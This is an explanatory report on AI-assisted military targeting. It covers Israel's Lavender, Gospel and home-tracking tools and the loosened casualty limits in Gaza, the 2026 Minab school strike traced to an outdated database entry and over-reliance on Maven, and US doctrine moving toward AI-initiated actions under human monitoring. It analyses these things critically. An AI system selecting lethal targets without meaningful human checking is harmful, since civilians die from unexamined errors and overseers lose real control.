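At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas-led gunmen attacked southern Israel, the Israeli military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers launch air strikes in Gaza on even the lowest-ranking militants and put up to 20 civilians at risk in each strike. Within weeks, intelligence officers were also using software to help list people and buildings to bomb. Each change made the other more important. The old rules seldom allowed strikes on junior militants at home, so a long list of them would have been of little use, and the looser rules would have led to fewer strikes if officers had soon run out of names.

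The gunmen killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. By August 2026, Israel's war against Hamas had killed more than 73,000 people in Gaza, according to Gaza Health Ministry figures reported by PBS. The ministry is part of the Hamas-led government and does not separate civilians from fighters in its count.

Most public knowledge of the software comes from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. *A mass assassination factory* (+972 Magazine, 2023) draws on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, and *Lavender* (+972 Magazine, 2024) on six intelligence officers who served in the war. The New York Times revealed the order of 7 October in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), which draws on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers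 and officials. The reporters checked the orders with officers who knew them. Most of these people spoke anonymously. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the Lavender account.

### Three tools

In earlier wars in Gaza, a shortage of targets limited the bombing. Intelligence officers vetted militants and buildings one at a time and kept the results in a "target bank". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said they sometimes added only 50 targets a year. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force had nothing of military value left to hit after three weeks of bombing in 2014 and ten days in 2021.

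In 2019 the army set up a division of several hundred people to find targets with AI, and Kochavi said it produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war. By its own count, the military attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or about 430 a day. According to Kingsley, the air force used up much of the old target bank within days, and five officers described being encouraged to propose a certain number of new targets each day.

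| Tool | What it does | What it produces | Who approves the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel | Combines intelligence from several sources to find buildings that militants are thought to use | Recommendations to bomb particular buildings | An officer, after what one source called a brief look |
| Lavender | Scores people from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants | A list of suspected militants, up to 37,000 at its peak | An officer, after checking that the person is a man |
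| Where's Daddy? | Tracks listed people, apparently through their phones | An alert when one of them enters his home | A targeting officer, who marks the house for bombing |

The table follows +972 Magazine's account, which the military disputes. All three tools are decision-support systems. Officers approved the targets and pilots dropped the bombs, so a person had formally selected each target.

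According to the magazine, Lavender learns from data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an allied group. It looks for the same characteristics in nearly everyone else in Gaza, and people above a certain score become potential targets. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of characteristics that such a system could use, including frequent changes of address and a new phone every few months, but doesn't name Lavender. If Lavender used characteristics like these, the war would have made many civilians look more suspicious, because bombing drove most of them from their homes and people often lost or swapped their phones.

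A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Software trained on such data may flag people who behave like rescue workers, even if it makes no technical error.

Relatively junior officers could add people to the home-tracking tool. One told the magazine that he had added about 1,200 on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

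### Checking for a man's voice

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and concluded that the system was 90 per cent accurate. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the system had marked someone, according to +972 Magazine.

A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking whether the voice was a man's or a woman's. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant Lavender had probably made a mistake. B. did dozens of checks a day. Even 90 would have taken only half an hour, so he could probably have spent longer on each one, unless other work filled his day.

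The check could catch a mistake if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son or brother. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind.

At least eight officers told Kingsley and his colleagues that the amount of checking varied between units. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units it was enough for Lavender to list him. The same man might therefore have been confirmed as a target in one unit but not in another.

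### What 90 per cent could mean

If 90 per cent of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were militants, then 3,700 were not. But "90 per cent accurate" could also mean that Lavender correctly classified 90 per cent of militants and 90 per cent of everybody else, in which case a far larger share of the people it marked would not have been militants.

If 3 per cent of the people Lavender scored were militants, then out of every 1,000 people it would correctly mark 27 of the 30 militants and wrongly mark 97 of the other 970 people. Only about 22 per cent of the 124 people marked would be militants. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members, or 1.3 per cent of Gaza's 2.3 million people. At that rate, only about 11 per cent of those marked would be militants.

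+972 Magazine's description favours the first meaning. Staff drew their sample from people Lavender had already selected, so it shows what share of the selections were right. The size of the list also fits the first meaning better. Under the second meaning, if 3 per cent of the population were militants, Lavender would have marked about 285,000 of Gaza's people, nearly eight times the magazine's highest figure.

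The reports don't establish what the army measured. The magazine's sources gave the result of the check but not the sample or the rules for judging it. In one place the article describes 90 per cent accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and in another it describes the remaining 10 per cent as people outside the armed wing. Affiliation with Hamas is broader than membership of its armed wing, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. If staff counted clerks employed by Hamas as correct matches, more than 3,700 of the people marked were not militants. Fortune's summary, that the system was "only 90% accurate in identifying militants", could have either meaning.

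The figure also applies only to the score threshold used at the time of the check. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. Suppose 20,000 people score above a high threshold, and 90 per cent of them are militants. If officers then lower the threshold and add 17,000 people, of whom only 60 per cent are militants, the list will include 8,800 people who aren't militants. That is 24 per cent of the list, but anyone relying on the original check may still believe it is 10 per cent.

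The Norwegian manual requires that a target be more likely than not to be lawful. A 90 per cent chance would meet that standard, but a 22 per cent chance would fail all of the national standards. Even if nine in ten people on the list are militants, a man whose score is just above the threshold may be much less likely to be one.

### Limits and ranks

The Israeli military has four levels of permitted risk to civilians. Kingsley reports that Level Zero allows no risk, Level One up to five civilian deaths, Level Two up to ten and Level Three up to 20. The order of 7 October made Level Three standard.

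| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| Before the war | Officers approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths; they sometimes accepted up to five, and rarely ten or more |
| 7 October 2023 | Mid-ranking officers could risk up to 20 civilians in a strike on any militant; strikes close to sensitive sites such as schools needed senior approval |
| 8 October | Strikes could endanger no more than 500 civilians a day in total |
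| 10 October | The leadership removed the daily limit |
| 5 November | Officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a junior militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry |
| Late January 2024 | Nearly all strikes that endangered more than ten civilians needed special permission, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders |

The daily limit of 500 civilians was unusual because it applied to all strikes combined. At 20 civilians a strike, officers would have reached it after 25 strikes. Military officials described the limit as a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might see it as a quota. Its removal left officers free to approve as many strikes as they thought lawful.

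+972 Magazine had reported similar limits eight months earlier. One source said officers could kill up to 15 civilians alongside a junior militant, and another said up to 20. B. remembered a limit of 15 in the first week, then five, then more again. The Times's account does not mention the drop to five, though units may have had different instructions. Yuval Abraham, who wrote the +972 article, says in the magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that he wants at least three witnesses for an undocumented claim. His article attributed the limit to two witnesses, so the Times's later confirmation of the order considerably strengthens that part of his account.

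The army accepted many more civilian deaths in strikes on senior commanders. The magazine's sources said it had on several occasions authorised killing more than 100 civilians to kill one battalion or brigade commander, and about 300 to kill Ayman Nofal. Four officers told the Times that strikes endangering more than 100 civilians needed approval from senior generals or sometimes political leaders. These strikes did not depend on Lavender, since the army already knew who the commanders were.

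An officer whom +972 Magazine calls A. said the army applied the limit to junior militants without weighing each man's importance against the likely harm. If so, the army treated the limit as an allowance, as critics of fixed numbers had feared.

The choice of weapon also increased the danger to families and neighbours. Three sources said the air force used only unguided bombs on the junior militants whom Lavender had marked, because it didn't want to waste expensive ones on them. Some people in tall buildings were safer as a result, since hitting a single floor required an expensive bomb, which officers wouldn't use on a junior militant.

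### Sixteen residents, fifty-two people

A casualty limit works only if somebody knows roughly how many people are in the building. In the most careful cases, officers hacked a target's phone to listen to the people around him, or spent more than an hour tracing the phones of the building's other residents. They often lacked the time to do this for junior militants, according to seven officials and soldiers who spoke to the Times.

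Officers usually relied on a simple model to estimate how many people were in a building. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate how many residents had left each one. It then assumed that every building in a sector had emptied at the same rate. In an example from +972 Magazine, if half the residents of a neighbourhood had left, the software counted a house with ten residents as holding five people.

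This kind of model can estimate a neighbourhood's population correctly but still be badly wrong about a single house, because people who stay behind in a war often gather in one place. The Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City had 16 residents before the war. Two brothers who survived its bombing by Israel on 16 November 2023 said that 52 people were inside and at least 42 died. If the model had assumed that 80 per cent of the area's people had left, it would have put about three people in the house, few enough to pass even a limit of five. The phone network had also failed several hours earlier, so tracing residents' phones might have suggested that the house was empty. The military said it had been trying to destroy a tunnel.

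Estimates also went out of date. In one case the target was at home at 8 p.m., but he had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building. The home-tracking tool's alert may have been correct when it was sent, but nobody checked again before the strike.

From November, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was producing dangerously inaccurate estimates, according to two US officials cited by Kingsley. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use drones to check for civilians. But the military rarely tried to count the dead, 11 officers said, so it could hardly tell how wrong the model was. +972 Magazine's sources said the army had also stopped checking whether strikes on junior suspects had killed the intended man. Without those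 checks, it couldn't learn from those strikes whether Lavender had chosen the right people.

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the military's digital tools and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It judged phone location data too inaccurate to inform military decisions, especially after the damage to Gaza's networks.

### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies much of this. In a reply to the Guardian, which had also reported on Lavender, it said it did not use any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It said its information systems were only tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions and the IDF's own further restrictions. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed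 groups, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

The IDF also denied setting acceptable harm by category. It said that its procedures require officers to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, and that it does not strike when the harm would be excessive. Commanders judge this from all the information they have before a strike, so the result alone cannot show that they judged wrongly. The IDF said that members of organised armed groups and anyone taking a direct part in hostilities are lawful targets, and that its policy on this did not change during the war.

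The IDF said it considered surrounding buildings, civilians and infrastructure when choosing munitions. It said that unguided bombs were standard in advanced armed forces, that aircraft systems calculated a precise release point for them, and that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided. It accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields and placing fighters and equipment in homes, hospitals, mosques, schools and UN buildings. It said it directed strikes only at military targets, took steps to reduce civilian harm and investigated exceptional incidents. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

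The military denied to +972 Magazine that a kill list existed and called its AI tools "auxiliary". An IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information, according to UPI (2024). The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but said its methods had consistently followed the law. It called the conflict "unprecedented", citing the scale of the Hamas attack, militants' efforts to hide among civilians and Hamas's tunnels. It said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied only on Lavender.

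Some of these statements are compatible with the officers' accounts. A policy can require independent verification even if a hurried unit skips it, and most bombs overall can be guided even if officers used only unguided ones on junior targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. In November 2023 its spokesman said that Gospel produced targets "at a fast pace".

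The accounts conflict more directly over whether Lavender makes predictions. Sixteen soldiers and officials told the Times that databases including Lavender were lists of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which fits the IDF's description fairly well. But +972 Magazine also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He said a system had found "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants, and that the unit ranked the results and set a threshold. He stressed that people made the final decisions. He didn't name Lavender, and his example was from 2021, but the footage is hard to reconcile with a denial that the military uses any such system. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, argues that outsiders can't fully test the claims unless the IDF gives them access to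 its systems.

### Longer lists and looser limits

The order of events suggests that software does not explain the start of the bombing. The leadership raised the casualty limit on the first day, about two weeks before the army gave sweeping approval to Lavender's lists. In the first five days the air force hit 2,687 targets. Half were what the army calls "power targets", mostly tower blocks and public buildings. Sources told +972 Magazine that the army attacks these mainly to pressure civilians. The air force's chief of staff said each contained a legitimate military target. Gospel may have helped find some of the power targets.

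The magazine's sources disagree about what happened next. One, E., said mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. If so, the bombing was ending as Lavender came into wide use. Another source said officers put tens of thousands of suspects identified by Lavender into the tracking system a few weeks into the war.

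A hypothetical example can separate the effects. Suppose software increases the number of strikes from 100 to 1,000, and looser limits raise the average number of bystanders killed per strike from 0.5 to 5. Suppose also that every strike kills its target, and that one in ten men targeted is a civilian.

| | Tight limits | Loose limits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 strikes | 60 civilian deaths | 510 civilian deaths |
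| 1,000 strikes | 600 civilian deaths | 5,100 civilian deaths |

Either change alone makes the toll about nine or ten times larger, and together they make it 85 times larger. Going back to the tight limits would reduce the toll to 600 with the same software. Better identification would help much less. If analysts found all 100 wrongly marked men and cancelled those strikes, 4,500 civilians would still die, because most of the dead are people who were near a real militant.

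In Gaza the limit probably mattered even more than this, because it also affected how much of the list officers could use. B. said that when the limit fell to five, attacks became very difficult, since officers couldn't bomb a house while the whole family was at home. The software still made the looser limit deadlier by supplying so many homes to apply it to. But commanders decided to accept a 10 per cent error rate, attack people at home and use unguided bombs, and they could have used the same tools to check more carefully for civilians.

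### Findings since 2025

+972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* draws on accounts from 15 intelligence and security officers who took part in strikes against Hamas's tunnels. It reports that the army bombed residential areas when it knew only roughly where a commander was underground. American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 also relied on imprecise locations, but the Israeli army was willing to accept a much higher civilian toll, up to "triple-digit numbers" for a senior commander. A better list of suspects would not have helped in these cases, because the army lacked the target's exact location.

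By late 2025 Abraham had also reported on an internal Israeli intelligence database, which implied that 83 per cent of Gaza's dead were civilians. That figure may be too high if it counts everyone whom intelligence officers had not recorded as a dead militant as a civilian, because the army had stopped checking many strikes on junior suspects. It also does not measure Lavender's accuracy. If a strike killed everyone in A.'s example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians, 91 per cent of the dead would be civilians even though Lavender had identified the man correctly.

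Israel has also built a large facial-recognition system in Gaza, according to West Point's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war. Facial recognition may identify a person more reliably than phone tracking, since someone else could be carrying his phone, but it doesn't show that he is a fighter.

Israeli attacks have killed at least 1,273 people since a ceasefire began in October 2025, according to Health Ministry figures that PBS reported in August 2026. The figures don't separate civilians from fighters, so they can't show whether officers were following tighter limits.

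That month the military also announced it would not open a criminal investigation into its April 2024 strikes on a World Central Kitchen aid convoy, which killed seven people. It said officers had mistaken people in the vehicles for armed Hamas members, but that the commanders' decisions "did not raise reasonable suspicion of criminal misconduct", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The charity says it had coordinated the convoy's movements with the military, and the vehicles had its logo on their roofs. After the strikes, the military removed two officers from their posts and reprimanded three others. As of December 2024, the Times knew of no other officers who had lost their posts over the air campaign.

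## 2026: The Iran campaign and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Americans who prepared the strike apparently expected no children there, because their files still listed the building as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force. In Gaza, by contrast, Israeli officers often approved strikes they expected to kill civilians.

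This account comes mainly from unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They spoke to Bloomberg for an article that the Los Angeles Times ran in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. They described an accumulation of small failures instead of one catastrophic decision, and said there were limits on what they could share. The Pentagon has published nothing that outsiders could use to check what they said.

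The exact death toll is still uncertain. UN investigators counted at least 156 dead, while Iranian state media reported 168. In July, the Associated Press reported in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), carried by 95.5 WSB, that nobody had yet established how many munitions hit the school or produced a complete list of the victims.

### A school in an old file

American intelligence had identified the Minab site as a military compound years before the war, and the school stands on land that was once part of it. Commercial satellite images show that by about 2017 walls and entrances separated the school from the naval base next door. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, rows for school assembly and play markings on the ground. The school operated openly, so an analyst could have identified it from public sources.

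At least one analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them, according to Bloomberg. But the remarks went into a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. More than six years later, the main entry still described a Revolutionary Guard facility. The analyst may have lacked the authority to change that entry, or may have assumed that somebody else would see the remarks. Whoever ran the two systems could have linked them, or had someone copy important remarks across by hand.

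In 1999, American officials also knew the Chinese embassy's new address, but nobody had entered it in the targeting databases. The Minab error was harder to catch in one respect, because the building's coordinates were correct and checking them would not have revealed the mistake. Catching it required checking whether the Guard still used the building.

An entry for the school on the no-strike list might have prompted that question, because the building would have been listed as both a school and a military target. Staff would have had to resolve the contradiction before going further. This would have worked only if someone had compiled the list independently of the target files, since copying the old classification would have repeated the mistake.

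### A thousand targets in a day

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming aerial assault, the officials said. The Pentagon wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They hit 13,000 in the first weeks, according to Pentagon figures that The Atlantic reported and a Russian news site relayed. If "the first weeks" means four weeks, US forces hit an average of about 460 targets a day, less than half the first day's total.

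The Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's list because it defends the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz, and sometimes disrupts shipping there. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, along with other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. It is not publicly known how much of the ranking the software did. Whoever or whatever did it, the ranking concerned how useful the strike would be if the listing was correct, and a Guard naval facility would rank high in a plan to keep Iran from closing the strait.

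Staff used to spend hours preparing target lists and assessing how each target fitted the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes. Staff could have spent the hours saved checking old entries for accuracy, but the administration's order had also shortened the time for finalising targets.

Many people could still have stopped the strike. According to Bloomberg, a target traditionally goes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, operational commanders and launch crews. An imagery specialist with a recent picture was well placed to see the pitch and the painted walls. A lawyer who received a file on a Guard facility had much less evidence that the site was a school, and a launch crew with only coordinates had almost none.

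The commander could also have asked the intelligence agencies to re-examine the target, as the doctrine then in force recommended for targets validated long before. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting, officials said senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets in Iran. They said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike on the school.

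The warnings CNN describes seem to have concerned Iranian targets generally, so they don't show that a commander knew about this school. Still, a commander who knows that some files are old, but not which ones, has good reason to order a check of all of them.

The building had been on file for years, so nobody had to strike it within minutes of finding it. Hitting many targets at once may well have required surprise, but Central Command could have reviewed its fixed targets months earlier without losing that surprise, rather than leaving the review until the last few days. Alternatively, it could have postponed the targets with the oldest files to the second day of the war.

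### One person where there had been ten

After the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian harm. Their work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, assessing who is likely to be present and developing less dangerous ways to strike. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut staff across several teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one.

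No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed the cuts and a decision not to involve the remaining staff in planning and operations. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years.

The cuts mattered because checking targets takes time. If each of 1,000 targets needed 20 minutes, a team of ten would finish in a little over four eight-hour days, while one person would need 42. Even the full team would have struggled with a list that planners finalised in the last days of February, unless it had started earlier or concentrated on the riskiest sites. Those should have included an old compound with a wall through the middle and a football pitch on one side, but somebody would have had to look at a picture of it before deciding which sites were risky.

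Bloomberg's sources were unsure whether a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about Minab. Their caution is reasonable, because a specialist who received only the classification and an old image might have mapped the neighbourhood around the supposed Guard facility without questioning whether it was one. Still, these specialists' job was to look for civilians, and a school's assembly ground is fairly easy to recognise.

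The cuts later became part of an attempt to impeach Hegseth. A resolution from Republican Representative Thomas Massie accused him of causing the deaths at the school by dismantling safeguards that Congress had required by law, according to CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?*. Hegseth dismissed the charges as "partisan policy disagreements". In November the House voted 211 to 204 to send the resolution to a committee, which effectively killed it, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*. The vote did not establish what caused the strike, since many Republicans were unhappy with how Hegseth was running the war but did not think his conduct deserved impeachment.

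### Accuracy and the casualty limit

The missiles appear to have hit the target their users chose. UN investigators found direct impacts on the centre of the school and concluded that the building was "the intended point of impact". They ruled out a stray missile and accidental damage from an attack on the naval base. People made the mistake before launch, when they selected the building as a target.

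A civilian casualty limit would not have helped either, even if the Pentagon had kept one and set it at zero. Staff who mistook the school for a Guard facility could have estimated zero civilian casualties even though the building was full of children. The strike would then have met the limit, and nobody would have had to refer it to a higher authority. If someone had referred it anyway, the general or the president would have seen the same wrong classification.

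If staff had known about the school, they would not have needed a limit to rule out attacking it, because a school in ordinary use is not a lawful target. But even a plan that spared the school might have put explosions close to it, since investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base next door. A low limit could then have protected the children by pushing planners to use smaller warheads against the base or to drop the aim points nearest the wall.

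The planners could also have waited until night, when the two missiles would have destroyed an empty school instead of killing more than 150 people. The missiles hit between 10.30 and 11.30 in the morning, during the school week. But planners who thought the building was a military office had no reason to avoid working hours, and may have preferred them.

The 2009 edition of the procedure for estimating civilian harm rules out images more than 180 days old. Yet Pentagon investigators found that outdated imagery contributed to the attack, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg report, published by The Straits Times. Perhaps the current edition has a different rule, or staff did not follow the rule. Or an analyst may have had a recent image and used it only to count people near the target. A published investigation could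 show which explanation is right and whether the Pentagon needs a better rule or better compliance with the existing one.

### What the UN mission found

The fullest public findings come from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022 to investigate the repression of protests. Its report, published on 17 September 2026, also accuses the Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity. The mission interviewed 73 people for the whole report and studied satellite images, videos and munitions. According to its reconstruction, as reported in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the first missile struck the lower floor of the two-storey school. After a brief interval, the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved.

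YAC News is a campaigning site, but news agencies reported the same main conclusions. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the school was clearly identifiable as civilian, and it found no evidence of military use. It made a similar finding about a strike the same day that killed 22 people at a sports complex in the city of Lamerd. Central Command denies attacking the city.

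The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, quotes the mission's conclusion on Minab that the US attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission called this recklessness, which is more serious than carelessness because it means going ahead despite a known risk. It did not claim that American commanders set out to kill schoolchildren.

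That conclusion depends on what the people who ordered the strike knew, which photographs of the school cannot show. CNN's reporting supports the mission's conclusion, since commanders who ignored warnings about old intelligence knew that some of their targets might be wrong. Bloomberg's reporting complicates this, because staff who believed that Maven was looking for stale information may honestly have thought that a person or the software had checked. But if they had no good reason to believe this, they had still not done everything feasible to verify the target.

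The two accounts also differ over the intelligence. According to Reuters, the mission said the US had relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify it. The officials in Bloomberg's report described an old classification and did not mention a commander. Both accounts could be right if a report placed the commander at the Guard's compound in Minab and staff thought the school was part of it. In that case the strike would resemble the failed attacks on Iraqi leaders in 2003. In *UN Report*, written for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, Anzalone (2026) reports that the mission also cited civil society organisations that thought the most likely explanation was outdated intelligence and other failures of verification.

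The findings have no binding legal force, though prosecutors might use them one day. In AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly says only the Iranian regime has committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department gave the report no credibility and noted that the administration had left the Human Rights Council over what it called anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism. Neither reply addressed the age of the target file.

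### The unpublished report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible for the strike, according to Bloomberg. On 5 March Reuters reported that an initial military inquiry had found US responsibility likely (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. In late June he said he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us". The official position is that the investigation continues and that the United States does not target civilians.

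Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the full investigation in March. A general from outside the command led it and submitted findings in April, according to CNN's sources. One official said the further delay was needed to study layers of mistakes that went back years. That explanation fits the history of the file, but it does not explain why the Pentagon could not release the facts it had already established. In October, people familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, though the decision was not final. By late November, according to The Atlantic, the Pentagon had still not explained the causes of the strike.

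The secrecy may also have put other people in danger. CNN's sources said that Central Command had restricted access to the investigators' interviews to a few officers, even though commanders still ordering strikes could have used them. If one target in every 1,000 involved an error like the one in Minab, 13,000 targets would include 13 such errors. One known case cannot establish that rate, but it gives commanders a reason to look for similar errors before the next strike.

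Central Command had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment by early July either. The first two stages cover little more than whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target, as it did in this strike. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the available information about a strike. One source told CNN that this review could not take place alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon feared a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The DIA's director lost his job after that, so analysts had some reason to be wary of volunteering unwelcome findings.

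Congress has tried to force publication. In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). A House defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after the investigation is complete to send the report to a committee. The 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon still called the investigation ongoing, even though officials had for months described the report as nearly complete.

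### Which control would have stopped it

The officials blamed old intelligence, compressed planning and too much reliance on software. These explanations overlap, but each suggests a different remedy. One way to weigh them is to ask, for each control, what would have happened if it had worked.

| Control | What it would have needed | Would it have stopped the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Main intelligence database | The analyst's remarks from 2019, or any later correction | Almost certainly |
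| No-strike list | An entry for the school, compiled independently | Very probably |
| Vetting by intelligence agencies | A recent image and somebody asking whether the Guard still used the building | Very probably |
| Civilian-harm review | Staff, time and a recent image | Probably |
| Certainty threshold | A rule that staff must discount old evidence | Possibly |
| Legal review and command approval | Information that was not in the file | Probably not |
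| Civilian casualty limit | An estimate that included the pupils | No |

Old data appears to be the most important cause. If the site's entry in the main database had been correct, the school would probably still be standing, even if staff had worked just as quickly, trusted Maven just as much and employed nobody to look for civilians. More time alone might have changed nothing, because reviewers in the Belgrade case had about three weeks and still missed the error. Without Maven, staff would have taken the site from the same database by hand.

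People who rely on large databases know that they all contain old entries. Suppose that 2 per cent of military buildings change their use each year. An analyst who was 95 per cent sure of a building's function when writing the file should be only about 78 per cent sure ten years later if nobody has checked the building since (0.95 multiplied by 0.98 to the tenth power). A commander who demanded 95 per cent certainty and considered the age of the evidence would have sent such a file back. The same threshold gives much less protection against outdated files if staff apply it to the original judgement without adjusting for age.

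Haste therefore explains why nobody caught the error, and commanders had more control over the schedule than over every entry in the database. The missing check would also have been quick. At five minutes per target, comparing 1,000 targets with recent images would have taken 83 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 11 analysts. Some changes would not be visible from above, but this one was. The age of the picture probably mattered more than the length of the review. An analyst could have seen the painted walls and play markings within 20 seconds in a picture from 2018, but might have found no mismatch after 20 minutes with a picture of the old compound.

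The officials' statements so far make a weaker case against the software. They said that some staff at Central Command relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and that it was unclear why. They did not claim that Maven mistook the school for a base. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that users of such tools commonly come to understand them differently from what the contract provides.

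Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, and a user who sees them together on one screen may assume that somebody has reconciled them. Central Command could have corrected that assumption by telling staff what the software did not check. Palantir had people with high-level clearances at the command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running, so the command could have asked them on site what it checked. If CNN is right that senior commanders ignored warnings about the intelligence, misplaced trust in Maven may explain their staff's actions better than it explains the commanders' own decision.

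After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and disqualifying facts. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these checks had already flagged some anomalies, but did not say how many they had missed. The checks might have stopped the Minab strike if they had covered the 2019 remarks, the recent images or a public record of the school. With only the old entry and reports based on it, they would have found no inconsistency. In February, some staff wrongly expected Maven to catch such errors. They now have better grounds to expect it, and so less reason to look at a recent image themselves.

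## 2026: US rules move from approval to monitoring

The Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine weeks after announcing its investigation into the Minab strike. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it, so the public knows its contents from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. According to a new chapter on the future of targeting, US forces will move from having people initiate actions towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

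### If the officer does nothing

The two arrangements differ most when the person in charge fails to act. If the officer is busy or unsure, a strike that needs their approval does not happen, but a strike started by software goes ahead unless they stop it.

"Actions" could mean steps milder than an attack, such as sending a drone for a second look or drafting a nomination for someone to approve. The Joint Staff evidently had attacks in mind as well, because it also wrote that faster wars and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Both passages are about the future. Doctrine guides commanders and staffs but does not authorise any weapon, and Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons, had not changed.

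In the new edition, the Joint Staff also warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It says that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, which call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it supplies none. An appendix adds that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking", and commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. The edition also has new material on reducing civilian harm, but this may owe little to Minab, since a spokesperson said the revision had taken several years.

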